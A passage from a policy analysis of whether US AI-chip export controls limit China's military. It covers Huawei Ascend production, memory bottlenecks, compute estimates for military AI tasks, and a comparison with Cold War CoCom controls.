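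By military standards, though, Horinger is enormous. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, the site could repeat the whole training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in three and a half days:

(9.7 × 10²⁴) ÷ (81,000 × 400 × 10¹²) ≈ 300,000 seconds

Huawei's chips are probably less efficient than that, but even at a quarter of the speed the run would take two weeks. There is no public sign that the PLA uses Horinger, but the site shows that China can be far behind the United States in total computing power and still have more than enough for a military project if the government gives the project priority.

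### How many chips Huawei makes, and how good they are

Analysts agree fairly closely on Huawei's recent output. Epoch estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the figure at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024. For 2026 Epoch expects 1.5 million, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, the difference in computing is greater:

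880,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 23 million ≈ 4 percent

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and forecasts 2 percent in 2027. It also says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's level. This seems inconsistent with its own forecast, since a company at 2 percent needs only a 25-fold increase to reach half.

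Forecasters disagree more about how fast Huawei can grow. SemiAnalysis observed that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, was using only a small part of its capacity for Ascend because phone chips were better business, and that this could change quickly. Epoch thinks the tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Without it, an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch breaks down the 1.5 million chips of 2026 by where their memory comes from:

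| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| HBM from stockpiles, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy lawfully. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. But on optimistic assumptions about new Chinese memory factories, Epoch estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030, so a small error about those factories would greatly change the long-term forecast.

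How well the chips perform depends on the task. The table compares Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 with the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for one user running a model with 70 billion weights on two chips.

| Chip | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 1,980 | 3,350 | 48 |
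| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 4,000 | 57 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 1,600 | 23 |

Huawei's 950DT does arithmetic at half the speed of a chip four years older, which makes it a poor choice for training. Its specifications suggest it runs a trained model slightly faster than the older chip. However, Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026, compared with 750,000 of the 950PR, which has slower memory.

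Software widens the gap in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the programming systems for Chinese chips bug-prone, unstable and badly documented. Developers can train on these chips, but at a higher cost. By contrast, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others. If true, Meituan's claim would be much better evidence of independence from Nvidia than the Huawei executive's statement.

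### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia argues that the PLA neither wants its chips nor buys enough of them to matter. Jensen Huang has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. Tom's Hardware reports that a company spokesman, John Rizzo, said advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, which makes the amounts in the PLA's tenders look trivial.

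Huawei's output partly supports Huang. If the armed forces had priority for Huawei's chips, they would probably have enough for most purposes. One percent of the company's 2026 production would be 15,000 chips, nearly a thousand times the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025.

His claim about reliance fits some uses better than others. It would be foolish to put a foreign chip that might fail or contain a hidden flaw into a missile, but a laboratory that uses one to model radar reflections on an isolated computer takes much less risk. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA tenders required domestic technology, but other units still asked for Nvidia chips by name. Those units may want Nvidia's software, or other Chinese customers may have already bought the available Huawei chips.

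Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips describes systems for training and serving the largest models. A military office that only wants to run a model needs far fewer. Two H100s can hold the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights, so sixteen can run eight copies. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a copy can read an intelligence report of 2,000 tokens in about 0.35 seconds. Writing a 300-token summary at 48 tokens a second takes about 6.3 seconds more. Even if each copy worked on only one report at a time, the eight would summarise about 105,000 reports a day, more than a large intelligence staff could read.

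Training is a different matter. The same sixteen chips would need about 31 years to train that model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens:

(6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (16 × 400 × 10¹²) ≈ 980 million seconds

The PLA can download a leading AI model instead of building one, though Nvidia is right that the PLA's known chip requests are far too small for building one.

The small number of chips is also a problem for supporters of the controls. If sixteen chips are enough to be useful, the restrictions have to stop very small shipments, which they have done poorly.

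### Which military tasks need many chips

CSET's study of the PLA's AI requests from 2023 and 2024 covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task or estimate how much computing each would take. The last column below gives rough orders of magnitude for the computing that typical systems need.

| Task | Main computing work | Advanced chips needed |
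|---|---|---|
| Recognising ships, submarines or camouflaged people in sensor data | Training and running small specialised models | One to a few dozen |
| Translating and summarising foreign documents and broadcasts | Running an existing language model | Two to a few dozen |
| Making deepfake videos | Running and adapting existing models | A few, or gaming cards |
| Teaching a group of drones to cooperate | Repeated simulation | Dozens to thousands |
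| Watching the world's news and social media to predict events | Running large models all day | Hundreds or more |
| Building a leading general-purpose model | Training from scratch | Thousands to tens of thousands |

Only the work in the last row is clearly the kind that chip restrictions might stop, and commercial laboratories do that work. Most of the PLA's requests seem to belong in the upper rows. It wanted to identify submarines from sonar recordings, help missiles tell targets from background clutter, and translate Ukrainian documents. It also wanted a deepfake system that could collect source material in at least ten languages.

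Image recognition shows how little computing some of this takes. Suppose a network needs 200 billion operations to examine one satellite picture. Training takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to work out how to correct each weight. If the network sees 100,000 pictures 300 times each, the total is:

3 × (200 × 10⁹) × 100,000 × 300 = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

One A100 sustaining 100 trillion operations a second would finish the job in 50 hours. An older V100, which falls below the country-wide limits, could also do it but would take longer. Restrictions on A100s might delay such a project by a few days.

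Larger systems are more exposed to chip restrictions. The PLA asked for one system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A developer might have to simulate millions of flights to train it, and a shortage of chips would limit how many designs it could try. The PLA also asked for storage and computing to map underwater noise, temperature and salinity, which produces huge amounts of data. Probasco and colleagues conclude that relaxing the controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop and deploy these technologies. Bresnick likewise thinks American chips matter because the PLA regards control of information as the key to winning wars, and AI is becoming essential to sorting that information.

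Drones and missiles themselves mostly carry small chips that the country-wide rule does not cover. An H100 can draw 700 watts, more than a small drone could supply. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer module for robots, draws at most about 60 watts and performs roughly 138 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second:

138 × 8 ≈ 1,100

That is well below 1,600, the lowest score at which the 2023 limits apply. Many weapons need much less, and China can make simple processors for them itself. End-user controls still forbid unlicensed sales to the PLA, but resellers have evaded those controls since before 2022. Such weapons need large chips mainly during development, when engineers train the software that the weapon's small chip will run.

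China's priorities also make the very best models less important. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told the House China committee that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use than about reaching human-level general intelligence. Luong adds that open models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese factories can gather industrial data with little dependence on the latest hardware. Restrictions on training would not stop that. A military that learned to use mediocre models well might gain more than one that had better models but did not know how to use them.

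### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Some critics think the controls created the competitor that Washington feared. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* credits the 2022 restrictions with spurring a separate Chinese hardware industry. That industry's chips now run popular models and are starting to train new ones.

According to Epoch, laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips could move some of their work to Huawei's Ascend chips and report the bugs they find. Huawei would then improve its software, and its designers would learn early what the next models will need. The improved chips would attract more laboratories. DeepSeek's reported plans fit this pattern. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites unnamed people familiar with the project and describes a site of about one gigawatt, nearly six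 times Horinger's present power. The site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

The timing weakens the claim that the controls started China's push to make its own chips. Huawei was selling Ascend chips before October 2022, and Hugging Face itself says China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom. Beijing was already spending heavily to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. The controls probably added urgency and customers to a programme that would have continued anyway.

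Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can't make more chips if it lacks memory and factory capacity. Restrictions on HBM and chipmaking machines limit both. Epoch expects that SMIC won't get beyond processes equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. So far, the controls have probably done more to improve Huawei's software and bring it orders than to increase the number of chips it can deliver.

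Selling American chips, by contrast, adds to China's computing power immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By Epoch's figures, that is more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. Whether the sales are worth the risk depends partly on the time frame. An American planner worried about a war over Taiwan in 2027 should care most about the chips China has now, while one planning for 2035, the PLA's target date for an intelligentized force, has more reason to fear a stronger Huawei.

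### Obstacles that more chips would not remove

An earlier CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare found that defence experts worried about problems besides chips, including data, testing, networks and trust.

Data may be the hardest input for the PLA to get. To train a program that recognises an American submarine by its sound, it needs recordings of American submarines, which are built to be quiet. Several of its requests were for more basic recordings of the ocean with no submarine present. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own.

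Testing is difficult for similar reasons. A program that works on clear pictures in a laboratory may fail in fog, under jamming or when an enemy has painted false shapes on a runway. The PLA's short deadlines, often three to six months, leave suppliers little time to test in realistic conditions.

Even a well-tested AI system needs a network. Ships, aircraft and satellites use different equipment and message formats, and an enemy will try to cut the links between them. If the link fails, a ship in the Philippine Sea cannot use a model running on a thousand H100s in Beijing. Probasco and colleagues note that Chinese scholars often write about how hard it is to keep networks secure in peace and war.

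The PLA doubts its officers' ability to make decisions, which is one reason it wants AI to advise them. But those same officers will have to judge when the advice is wrong. The artillery specialists who found that DeepSeek's model assigned targets too readily caught an error that a less experienced officer might have accepted.

If one of these problems is the PLA's main obstacle, cutting its chip supply will make little difference until it solves that problem. But a military short of combat data can generate some by simulating battles, and it can test software in thousands of simulated storms. Both take a lot of computing, so a shortage of chips could make these other problems harder to solve.

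### The Cold War comparison

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet armed forces. It restricted computers, telecommunications, machine tools and other goods until 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares CoCom with the present controls on China.

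The evidence on whether CoCom worked is also incomplete. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control programme, estimated that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. But he was judging his own programme. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The historian Philip Hanson later concluded that the embargo had "probably" delayed Soviet military progress.

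A few smuggled goods could matter a great deal. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the machinery to mill them. Counting machine tools would not have shown how important that sale was, and counting Nvidia chips in PLA tenders has the same limitation.

CoCom also had trouble separating military buyers from civilian ones. Its members wanted to keep trading with the civilian Soviet economy, but that economy supported the armed forces. In the 1970s American officials shifted their attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them, much as BIS later restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips.

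The Soviet comparison is least reassuring about how well China can use the technology it obtains. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not absorb or spread foreign technology. Chinese companies are much better at this. DeepSeek built a leading model on H800s and published its weights for anyone to use, which probably helped the rest of the country more than a smuggled computer in a Soviet ministry did.
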